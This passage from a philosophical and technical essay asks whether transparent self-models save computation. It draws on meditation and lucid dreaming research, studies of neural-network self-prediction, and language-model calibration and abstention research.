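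Metzinger has a deeper reason to doubt both kinds of report. A person who says "I remember a state in which there was no self" draws on autobiographical memory, which presents the state as something that happened to her. He regards such reports as self-contradictory. One possible reply is that her brain may have stored what happened without any sense of a subject, and attributed it to her only when she recalled it. This would make the report coherent, but her description would still depend on a reconstruction that nobody can check against the original experience.

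### Meditation

In *Minimal phenomenal experience*, Metzinger (2020) looks for the simplest form of consciousness in reports of "pure awareness" during meditation. He draws on 14 case studies and 2 standard accounts from the earlier literature. His working hypothesis is that pure awareness lacks any sense of self, time or position in space. He proposes that its content is a model of tonic alertness, the brain's general level of wakefulness.

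Metzinger draws six features from these descriptions and the philosophical traditions behind them, to prepare a questionnaire for meditators. One feature is transparency and opacity. Another is low complexity, which makes pure awareness an awkward case for the efficiency argument. Someone who experiences almost nothing may have very little self-model to represent as a model. Her state might take little computation because it contains so little, even if what she does represent is opaque.

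A questionnaire can show which features meditators report together, such as whether those who report no sense of self also report no sense of time, but not how much computation the state uses. Asking people whether the state felt effortless wouldn't settle this, because seeing a face feels effortless even though vision uses a large part of the cortex.

Metzinger chose most of his reports from contemplative practitioners, which suits his purpose of finding clear examples. The same sample would be wrong for measuring the drawbacks of opacity, since people who found the practice harmful may have given it up. Long-term meditators may also describe their experiences in words they learned from their teachers, who taught them what to expect. If they did better than other people on a test of attention, their years of practice in concentrating would be enough to explain it.

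A meditator who reports that no self was present still kept her balance on the cushion, which required her brain to keep track of her posture. Her body therefore went on using a self-model, and much of the computation at issue in the efficiency argument continued, whatever had disappeared from her experience.

### Opacity as an estimate of precision

Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *'Seeing the Dark'*, propose a mechanism that could connect these cases. They start from predictive processing, in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. The brain estimates the precision of each prediction error to determine how much weight to give it. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a noisy signal has low precision.

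The robot's best correction weight for its dirty joint sensor was the sensor's share of the total precision. The sensor's noise had a variance of 12 and the filter's prediction had a variance of 4, so the weight was (1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 1/4) = 0.25.

According to Limanowski and Friston, opacity depends on a higher level predicting how precise the signals at a lower level will be and sending that prediction down. They treat this as a kind of mental action and identify it with introspective attention. On their account, a percept can lose its transparency when it comes under this control. Adjusting the weights on signals is not enough by itself, because parts of the visual system adapt to contrast without any instruction from higher levels, and this doesn't make anything seem unreal.

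On this view, a dream becomes lucid when something surprising in it leads the dreamer's brain to revise its expectations about precision. In derealisation, an illness or drug disturbs the precision of the error signals themselves. Higher levels register the change, and the world stops seeming real. Limanowski and Friston regard such disorders as rare failures of a generally useful ability. If they are right, the harm in depersonalisation is not a measure of the normal drawbacks of noticing the self-model as a model.

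They do argue that opacity normally ties up attention, so it requires computational effort and is unlikely to be the brain's default. They infer this from their theory and don't measure it. The inference also depends on what the attention would otherwise be used for. They describe introspective attention as a special case of the mechanism that directs all attention. If the brain has a fixed amount to allocate, turning some of it inward takes it away from the road or the conversation without increasing the total. A driver in heavy traffic might lose a lot this way, but someone sitting in an armchair would lose almost nothing.

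The account also leaves a gap between attention and opacity. A person straining to hear a faint noise downstairs is presumably also sending down predictions about which signals will be precise, but the noise still seems to come from downstairs and not from her own mind. Limanowski and Friston say that attention gives a percept the capacity to become opaque. Something else must determine whether it does, and most of the computation required for opacity may occur in that step.

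Their theory limits how opaque the self-model can be. A policy, meaning a planned sequence of actions, already includes expectations about how reliable its consequences will be. To assign confidence to the policy itself, the brain would need a policy for choosing policies, which would restart the regress of levels. They conclude that a person's beliefs about what she is currently doing are always transparent. For example, when she moves her eyes quickly to a new target, her brain suppresses the blur of the movement, and she can't choose to see it.

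If this is correct, the full opacity in Metzinger's prediction can never occur, so his prediction can't be tested. The argument is strongest for an action already under way. It doesn't rule out doubting one's policies between actions, as a chess player does when she reminds herself that she tends to overrate her attacks. It also fits poorly with patients who feel that their actions aren't their own, unless the brain can stay committed to an action without the feeling of performing it.

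### A level that tracks attention

In *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*, Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021) turned similar ideas into a simulation. Their agent has to keep its attention on an object, but its mind sometimes wanders. The lowest level of the model represents what the agent perceives, and the next represents whether it is focused or distracted. They added a third level for meta-awareness, the capacity to notice explicitly what one is conscious of. This level controls how much confidence the agent has in the evidence about its own attention.

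Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose a woman trying to follow her breathing thinks there is a 30% chance that she is distracted. Then she realises that she can't remember her last breath. If she takes this as good evidence, nine times as likely when she is distracted as when she is focused, the probability rises to 79%, and she brings her attention back. If she has little confidence in such evidence and treats it as only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to just 34%, and her mind goes on wandering.

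*Metacognitive Feelings* reports that, in a simulation, an agent with such a layered model goes through the cycle of wandering and refocusing familiar from meditation. The added level clearly helps the simulated agent by letting it catch its own lapses. The simulation does not estimate how much time or energy a human brain spends on meta-awareness, because Sandved-Smith and colleagues leave fitting the model to behaviour and brain activity for future work.

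The level also makes only the agent's model of its attention opaque. The agent can doubt its estimate of whether it is paying attention, but its model of its body is unchanged. A meditator who became very good at noticing distraction might therefore have an unusually opaque model of her attention but experience her body as usual.

### Self-knowledge as a condition of consciousness

Limanowski and Friston take transparency to be the default of conscious experience. Friston also co-wrote *A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025), which gives a system's knowledge of its own modelling a far more basic role. It sets out three conditions for consciousness. The third is "epistemic depth", in which information about what the brain currently believes circulates through the whole system, so that the brain's model of the world comes to contain the knowledge that the model itself exists.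 The paper proposes a "hyper-model" that controls precision at every level at once.

Laukkonen and colleagues' account conflicts with Metzinger's minimal definition of consciousness, which requires a model of the world that the system cannot recognise as a model. If their account is right, every conscious brain already does some of the computation that, according to the efficiency argument, brains evolved to avoid. Doubting one's self-model might then take little extra computation, because the brain would already be running the loop they describe.

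However, a system can know that a model exists without knowing that it may be wrong. *A beautiful loop* also distinguishes epistemic depth from self-consciousness, because epistemic depth belongs to the model of the world as a whole. A brain could have it and still take its sense of its own body at face value. *Awareness of being*, a later model of mindfulness and mind-wandering, suggests that attending to one's own modes of thinking could help produce epistemic depth, but calls this connection speculative.

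### Separating cost from unfamiliarity and illness

A person who does badly at a task while her self seems unreal may be short of computing resources, unused to the state, or ill. If she is unused to the state, her performance should improve with practice. If she is ill, it should vary with her distress and suffer even in tasks that give her no reason to think about herself. If the state uses computing resources that the task needs, healthy people who have practised for years should still do worse in it, and the more attention the task demands, the worse they should do.

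Experienced meditators would be good subjects for such a test if they did something harder than sitting still, such as tracking a moving target. An experimenter could sound a tone at random moments, which on some trials would mean "check whether your attention has wandered" and on others "check whether the light is on". If the first kind of check disrupted their tracking more than the second, and the gap widened as the target sped up, that would be evidence that self-monitoring takes more resources than checking something in their surroundings, though the evidence would concern only their model of attention.

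Lucid dreams, depersonalisation and meditation don't show whether people function less well under pressure when they notice the self-model as a model. The lucid dreamer is asleep, the person with depersonalisation is unwell, and the meditator has set other tasks aside. Lucid dreaming does show that someone can doubt much of what she experiences and remain a self, and the calm reports of some mystics and meditators count against the idea that a weakened sense of self must be disabling. But these cases could miss an impairment that appears only under pressure, so they give the efficiency argument little support and don't refute it.

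## From evolved brains to trained networks

Neurons use energy when they fire, so a brain can save energy as well as time by not representing something. If training favours transparent self-models for the same reason, they must also save a trained network something. They don't save processing time in the transformers behind current language models.

### Time and depth

A language model produces text one word piece at a time. Each word piece takes one forward pass, a run of the network from input to output, in which the network multiplies lists of numbers by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A layer that turns a list of 1,000 numbers into another list of 1,000 does a million multiplications, whether the result represents a street plan, the network's own skill at arithmetic, or nothing. Ordinary hardware still multiplies by weights that training has set to zero. Longer texts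 take more work because attention compares each new word piece with the earlier ones, but a standard transformer does the same amount of work for any two texts of the same length.

Such a network therefore runs no faster if it fails to represent its self-model as a model. An engineer might save time by noticing that a smaller network could do the same job, but training doesn't change the network's size.

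Doubt also needn't delay a network the way it delays an animal that has slipped on a branch, because one forward pass can compute an estimate and its reliability in parallel. But layers run in sequence, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on earlier ones. If a 40-layer network needs 30 layers to estimate how good it is at a task, it has only ten left to check the estimate and act on the result.

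### Sharing space

A network also has a limited number of weights, and its layers pass on lists of numbers (vectors) of limited length. Networks can still represent more features, meaning properties such as "this text is in French", than their vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, a vector of 2,000 numbers can represent more than 2,000 features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory.

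In the simplest case, a single number represents two features. Feature A makes the number positive and feature B makes it negative, so the next layer can read A from the positive part and B from the negative part. This fails when both are active, because they partly or wholly cancel. But if each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000. The readout has to be nonlinear, treating the positive and negative parts differently. Shi and colleagues note that the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

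The feature "this self-model is only a model" would always be active, so like the always-on pixel in the catching game, it would take almost no room and have no effect. A feature that is active only when the self-model is likely to be wrong would be more useful. If it is active on 1% of inputs, it can share a dimension with another rare feature and almost never collide with it. If it is active on 30% of inputs, it collides 30 times as often but is also useful 30 times as often. So the rarity of errors is not a reason to leave out the warning, at least in terms of storage.

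The network also has to compute when to give the warning. Shi and colleagues describe certain families of yes-or-no tasks for which a network that computes all the answers has to be wider than a layer that only stores them. This result doesn't establish how much capacity a single warning needs. In a hypothetical network with a billion weights and vectors of 2,000 numbers, one added unit that reads a whole vector and writes back to it uses 4,000 weights, or 0.0004% of the total. A thousand such units would use 0.4%. Transparency can therefore save capacity, but probably not much unless detecting the errors is very complicated.

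### Does training prefer simple solutions?

Even a small saving could matter if training removed everything that didn't contribute to success. One common technique, weight decay, comes close by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight and nothing else affects it, 37% of the weight is left after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. So a connection that carries useless information about the self-model would slowly disappear.

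Weight decay also affects superposition, the sharing of dimensions among features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a toy model with 1,000 possible features and 10 to 100 dimensions, in which weaker weight decay led to stronger superposition. Strong weight decay might therefore leave a large network with less room for rare features, such as a warning about its self-model, than its size suggests.

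Training may also favour simple solutions more generally. In "grokking", a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that in modular (clock-face) arithmetic, this shift coincides with a collapse in several indirect measures of complexity, though it notes that one of these measures can be well above the true value.

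Other evidence suggests that ordinary training often does not reach the simplest solution. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Its top prediction for the next turn was always legal. But when two routes led to the same junction and had the same destination, the model continued them identically only 65% of the time. A model with a single simple map would always continue them identically. The trained model's internal vectors used the equivalent of about 160 dimensions. Training with a different objective reduced this to about 53 and gave slightly better results.

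Even a strong preference for simplicity wouldn't clearly favour transparency. If a network's estimate of its own ability fails in many situations, the network could learn a separate correction for each one, or it could learn one general signal that the estimate is unreliable, which may well be simpler.

### When self-monitoring takes time

Self-monitoring takes extra time for a language model that reasons in writing, because each additional token requires another forward pass. Adding a 50-token remark about its own reliability to a 1,000-token answer increases the model's work by at least 5%. Adding a 10-token check after every 20 tokens increases it by at least 50%. But a check can also prevent wasted work. A 50-token remark that might stop the model from writing 1,000 tokens along a mistaken line of reasoning saves time on average if it has more than a 5% chance of doing so.

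Extra word pieces can help a network even when they have no meaning. In a number puzzle, Teoh and colleagues inserted eight meaningless "pause tokens" after the question, giving the network more computation to plan with before it wrote a solution. Studies that measure the value of written self-monitoring should therefore compare it with filler of the same length. Otherwise, an improvement that seems to come from self-knowledge could come from the extra computation.

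Their main method shows that a network can also use self-prediction to save time. They trained a transformer together with a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next word piece. By repeating this step, the small network can draft several word pieces without running the transformer. The transformer then checks the whole draft at once and keeps only the part that passes. On Wikipedia text, one version had an average of 4.59 drafted word pieces pass per round and wrote 3.21 times as fast as the transformer alone. On computer code, it wrote 2.38 times as fast.

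This system is functionally opaque in one respect, because it discards its self-model's predictions when they fail a check. Skipping the check would be even faster, so the check does take extra resources, consistent with premise 3 of the efficiency argument. But the check is what makes a fast, fallible self-model useful, since without it the self-model's errors would end up in the text. Engineers designed the check, however, and ordinary training might never have produced it.

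### No reward, or a penalty?

Training can leave a network with a transparent self-model in two ways. It can penalize opacity, so that a network that begins to represent its self-model as fallible scores worse and loses that ability. Or it can never reward opacity, as with the catching network, whose schema was always correct during training.

If training disfavors opacity, strengthening the connections that carry information about the self-model's fallibility raises the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). If training neither favors nor disfavors opacity, strengthening them leaves the loss unchanged. Only the first case fits the claim in Metzinger's *Précis* that transparency is an advantage. The second is closer to his earlier claim that brains were under no pressure to overcome naive realism.

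A penalty for long answers could discourage written self-monitoring, which would be real pressure to save computation. Human raters who marked down answers that admit a weakness might produce a similar result, but for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Weight decay is a borderline case of efficiency pressure, because it slightly weakens any connection that training doesn't reward.

One could distinguish these cases by training a network to use warnings about its self-model, then training it further on tasks where the warnings make no difference. If the further training just doesn't reward the warnings, they should fade through weight decay or as new learning overwrites them. If the warnings take up capacity that the tasks need, they should disappear faster, especially in small networks.

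The existing evidence fits an absence of reward somewhat better than a penalty. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that standard networks learn no explicit representation of normal activity in their own units. It adds units that learn this, and the training procedure then makes smaller changes when the activity is unusual. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked language models questions with checkable answers, such as whether a certain change to the prompt would change the model's answer. The models had some skill but made systematic errors, and the researchers tried to improve this ability through training. Neither result rules out a penalty, since a missing ability looks the same whether training removed it or never produced it.

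### Networks that predict their own activations

Does a self-model necessarily make a network more complicated? Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify inputs and also to predict some of their own activations, the values of their internal units. They expected the networks to make themselves simpler, because simple activity is easier to predict. The training loss was

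*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + (*w*₂/*n*) Σ(*â*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)².

Here *L*₁ is the classification error, *a*ᵢ is one of *n* activations, *â*ᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and the weightings *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the relative importance of the two tasks. Training could reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by changing the activations.

They measured complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since weights near zero contribute little. The second was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), a measure of the effective number of dimensions the network uses. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ* as *ε* shrinks, where *λ* is the RLCT. If every weight matters and the loss rises like a bowl around the minimum, *λ* is half the number of weights. Each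 weight that makes no difference lowers *λ* by 0.5.

The first task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The networks had a single hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, and the weighting on self-prediction was 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50. Premakumar and colleagues trained each version ten times and compared it with a network that didn't predict itself. Self-prediction narrowed the spread of the weights, and it lowered the RLCT at all four sizes. Wherever the network still learned the digits, the RLCT fell further as the weighting increased.

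The self-predicting networks did not classify digits any better than the baseline, which was already close to 100% correct on 10,000 new images. Most scored about the same or slightly worse, but those with 64 or 128 hidden units and a weighting of 20 or 50 failed to learn the digits properly. The RLCT values for those networks were meaningless, because training had not reached a minimum around which to measure them.

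On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the team used a larger network and weightings of 0.5, 1 and 2. Both measures of complexity fell, but only the RLCT fell steadily as the weighting rose. Accuracy again did not improve. On IMDB film reviews, which the network had to classify as favourable or unfavourable, the team used weightings of 100 and 500. Both measures fell, and accuracy rose slightly.

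Premakumar and colleagues estimated the RLCT values by random sampling around the trained weights. They chose the sampling settings partly by inspecting curves, and one standard check on the sampling gave lower values than they expected. Because the results agree across three tasks, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

These results count against the idea that a self-model must make the rest of the network more complex. But the researchers removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring, so the figures leave out the self-model. MNIST images have 784 pixels and show one of ten digits, so the largest MNIST network, with 512 hidden units, needs 784 × 512 + 512 × 10, or about 407,000, weights for classification. Predicting the hidden units from themselves takes another 512 × 512, or about 262,000. The self-model therefore made the rest of the network simpler but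 added 64% more weights during training.

The networks also don't represent their activations as representations. An activation might help to represent the loop of a 6, and the prediction is a number that should match that activation. Nothing in the network represents the activation as being about a digit or as possibly wrong. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real activation, but the network doesn't use the mismatch when it classifies an image. Its self-model is therefore transparent by the functional test.

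### Is self-prediction really what simplifies them?

The team discussed the results in a follow-up post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*. A regulariser is anything in training that discourages complicated solutions. One commenter suggested that the network might predict zero for every activation while training makes the activations very small. This would lower the loss without any real self-modelling.

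The team's reply gives a formula for the self-prediction loss. If the network predicts its activations **a** by multiplying them by a table of weights *W* and adding constants **b**, the loss is proportional to |(*W* − *I*)**a** + **b**|², where *I* is the table that copies every number unchanged. When *W* and **b** are zero, this reduces to |**a**|², and training shrinks the activations as the commenter described. When *W* equals *I* and **b** is zero, the network copies its activations perfectly, the loss is zero, and nothing pushes the activations to become simpler. So in this design the simplification comes from errors in the self-model.

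The team found that *W* moved towards *I* but did not reach it. This doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, because *W* can differ from *I* without causing errors if some combinations of activations never occur. Another commenter pointed out that the paper reports the networks' accuracy on classification but not on self-prediction. The team agreed that a comparison with directly penalising large activations would be useful.

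The comparison is still necessary because the narrower weights don't rule out the shrinking explanation. A network with smaller activations needs larger weights to produce the same output, but smaller activations also make the weights after them grow more slowly during training.

A later comment proposed that the networks had more capacity than their tasks required, and that self-prediction used up the excess. This fits the failure of the smallest networks. It also implies that a network working near its limits would have little capacity left for self-prediction. The efficiency argument depends on this kind of competition for capacity.

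Teoh and colleagues come closest to a replication in transformers, although they don't present their work as self-modelling. Their loss trains the transformer to have internal states from which a small network can predict the next state. They prevent training from adjusting the target state to fit the prediction, which keeps the states from collapsing into something trivial. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the same method and safeguard.

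With this safeguard, the taxi model still became much more compact. But a model trained to predict several future turns, and not its own states, used the equivalent of about 58 dimensions, almost as few as the 53 with self-prediction. Predicting further ahead may therefore explain most of the compression.

The effect on performance depended on the task. On the number puzzle, self-prediction one step ahead raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8%. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, self-prediction two steps ahead raised average accuracy on multiple-choice tests only from 58.82% to 59.21%, and the models became slightly worse at predicting the next word piece. The small network isn't needed after training, so a transformer can keep these changes without its self-model.

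### Networks that learn from damaging themselves

A self-model can also describe what would happen if the system changed. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built artificial networks of 24 components whose roles he knew but the learning program did not. Some components were critical, some had a partner that could replace them, and some worked only with a partner. The program switched components off and recorded how much the output changed. It learned from these results to predict the effects of changes it had not tried.

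Let *C*(*i*) be the effect of switching off component *i*, and *C*(*i*, *j*) the effect of switching off components *i* and *j* together. Their interaction is *C*(*i*, *j*) − *C*(*i*) − *C*(*j*). If two components back each other up, switching off either one alone might have an effect of 0.01 and switching off both an effect of 0.30. The interaction is then 0.28, which a ranking of components by their individual effects would not show.

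The program was good at finding backup pairs but failed to identify pairs that only worked together. Its average prediction error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 after it had tried 4 pairs to 0.015 after it had tried 56. When Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs, the error was 0.074.

He then had the system choose which of six pairs to switch off with the least harm. Its regret was 0 if it chose the best pair and 1 if it chose the worst. Choosing at random gave an average regret of 0.383. The table compares the learned self-model with simply adding the known effects of single components:

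| Kind of decision | Learned self-model | Adding single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Involving backup pairs | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Involving pairs that only work together | 0.561 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.261 | 0.286 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. But the two methods failed on different decisions, so the system could have done better by switching methods when its self-model was unreliable. If it had used the better method for each kind of decision, its average regret would have been 0.180, 31% lower than with the self-model alone. This is a best case, because the system would first have to identify the kind of decision. Tomaszewski also suggests that a practical system may have to choose between the methods according to its uncertainty.

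An earlier version of the method did account for uncertainty. It chose repairs for image-recognition networks by subtracting a quarter of the prediction's estimated uncertainty from the predicted benefit. In 35 runs on pictures of clothing, accuracy after damage was 0.55 percentage points higher than when the system chose only among repairs it had tested directly. In 82 runs on CIFAR-10, the difference was close to zero. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, did 4.4 points better than the learned repairs on CIFAR-10.

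Learning by self-damage takes much more computation than a flag or a confidence value. In the decision experiment, the system made 80 changes to itself and measured each on 12,000 inputs, for a total of 960,000 forward passes. Tomaszewski acknowledges that this could take a lot of computation in large models and that some changes might be unsafe or irreversible. A rule for choosing informative changes was no more efficient than choosing at random. In the last two experiments, the self-model was a separate statistical program, so they don't show that a network would develop such knowledge within its own weights.

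## Whether language models track the reliability of their own knowledge

A language model can be wrong both about the world and about how well it knows a subject. Information that its own answer may be wrong is the simplest kind of opaque self-knowledge. Researchers can easily measure it by comparing the model's confidence with whether its answers are correct.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70 should be correct. If only 50 are, it is overconfident.

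A calibrated model's confidence scores don't necessarily separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means that the confidence is no better than guessing.

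The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the early language models T5, BART and GPT-2 were not calibrated when they answered questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on a range of multiple-choice questions. They also showed models their own answers and asked for the probability that a particular one was true, and they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question at all. Those predictions reflected source material and hints in the prompt. But replacing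 one multiple-choice option with "none of the above" made calibration worse.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence in an answer from confidence in an ability. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. An estimate of how often it would succeed is more clearly a self-model than an estimate of how likely one particular answer is to be true. It also helps in deciding how many attempts to make. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³).

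### Recent measurements

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions required exact arithmetic or imagining how objects move. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model had to state its confidence in each answer.

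Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

Within each generation, the larger model had the better score. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121). Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation, so newer models were not always better.

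But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.24, though both are perfectly calibrated. So larger models may have better scores partly because they are more accurate, and a score above 0.1875 doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. Flash-Lite is badly calibrated, because its score is above 0.25, the worst a perfectly calibrated model can get.

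Developers usually train a model first to predict text (pretraining) and then to follow instructions and give answers that score well (post-training). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. The conversational format may be part of the problem, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

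*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining has the opposite effect. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If a phrase continues in a certain way 70% of the time, a model that gives this continuation a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% has an average penalty of 0.93. Rescaling probabilities that are systematically too high or too low would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct them.

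After post-training, a model may still contain good information about its reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of these models' probabilities over possible next word pieces is a much better guide to whether they are right.

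*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear formula can extract a well-calibrated estimate of a model's accuracy from its activations. But the model's stated confidence varies along a nearly perpendicular direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, which is about what we would expect from two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Calibration improved when the researchers shifted the activations so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate.

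Information that a researcher can extract from a model may have no effect on the model itself. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* makes this point about how models decide to decline questions. A model that always states 99% confidence is functionally transparent in that respect, even if an engineer can read a better estimate from its activations.

### Features for known and unknown names

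A more direct test is to change the internal signal and watch what the model does. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into features that often have a recognisable meaning. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The second responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

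Next, they strengthened these features while asking the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer use that feature's direction, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

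The features also affected how the model retrieved facts. Attention heads are the components that move information between words, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made the heads that fetch facts from a name attend to that name less.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before it had learned to decline questions. Post-training apparently taught the model to use this existing signal to decide when to decline. If so, the model didn't need extra capacity to develop a new way of detecting its own ignorance.

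*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal.

### Knowledge or familiarity?

These features might respond to whether a name is familiar to the model, which is different from whether the model has the facts needed to answer a question. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name could be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

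*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that familiarity and factual reliability can diverge in a Polish language model. It also tested whether the familiarity signal merely picks up odd spellings. The number of tokens in an athlete's name alone separated known athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, so spelling probably has some effect. But the signal also separated well-known names from obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97 when all the names were real.

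*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) distinguishes a model's familiarity with a name from the policy that uses it to decide whether to refuse. Of the models tested, only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without special prompting. Moving its activations one way along a single familiarity direction raised its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and moving them the other way lowered its refusal rate on unknown names from 73% to 0%. But on average, methods that examined a model after it had answered predicted its errors better than the familiarity signal did.

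Ferrando and colleagues did find a different feature that carries some information about the question as a whole. It is active just before the answer and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responds to ordinary text about unknown or undisclosed facts, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. However, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its output is true.

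Familiarity is probably best understood as a schematic self-model of knowledge. It replaces a long list of what the model can and cannot recall with something close to a single number. That number is often right because models usually know more about names that appear often in their training data. When the model uses familiarity to decline a question, its view of its own knowledge is functionally opaque. But familiarity can mislead, as when a question asks for an obscure fact about a famous name, and the model needs other information to detect the error.

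### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess because the usual scoring rewards it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly guessing the year of a battle. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing scores 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model should say that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer loses only 0.25 points, the same guess is worth 0.125 points. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The threshold is 20% for a penalty of 0.25, 50% for a penalty of 1, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

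One study of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems often uses the same all-or-nothing reward.

This kind of scoring penalises a model for acting on its doubt, however much computation the doubt takes. If the model becomes overconfident as a result, the cause is the penalty rather than a saving in computation, so its overconfidence isn't evidence for the efficiency argument.

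Language models often don't know the answer to a question, so it could be very useful for them to recognize when they don't. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can still avoid such errors by abstaining when it is uncertain.

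*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, proposes telling models the penalty for errors in advance. This would also be a good test of functional opacity. As the penalty rises, a model that uses an estimate of its own reliability should answer fewer questions, and most of the questions it skips should be ones it would have got wrong. A model that is merely cautious would skip questions regardless of whether it would have got them right.

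### Rewarding calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward used in training. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is *s*, the average reward works out as *s*² − (*q* − *s*)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. A 30% guess earns 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence and −0.40 if it states 100%.

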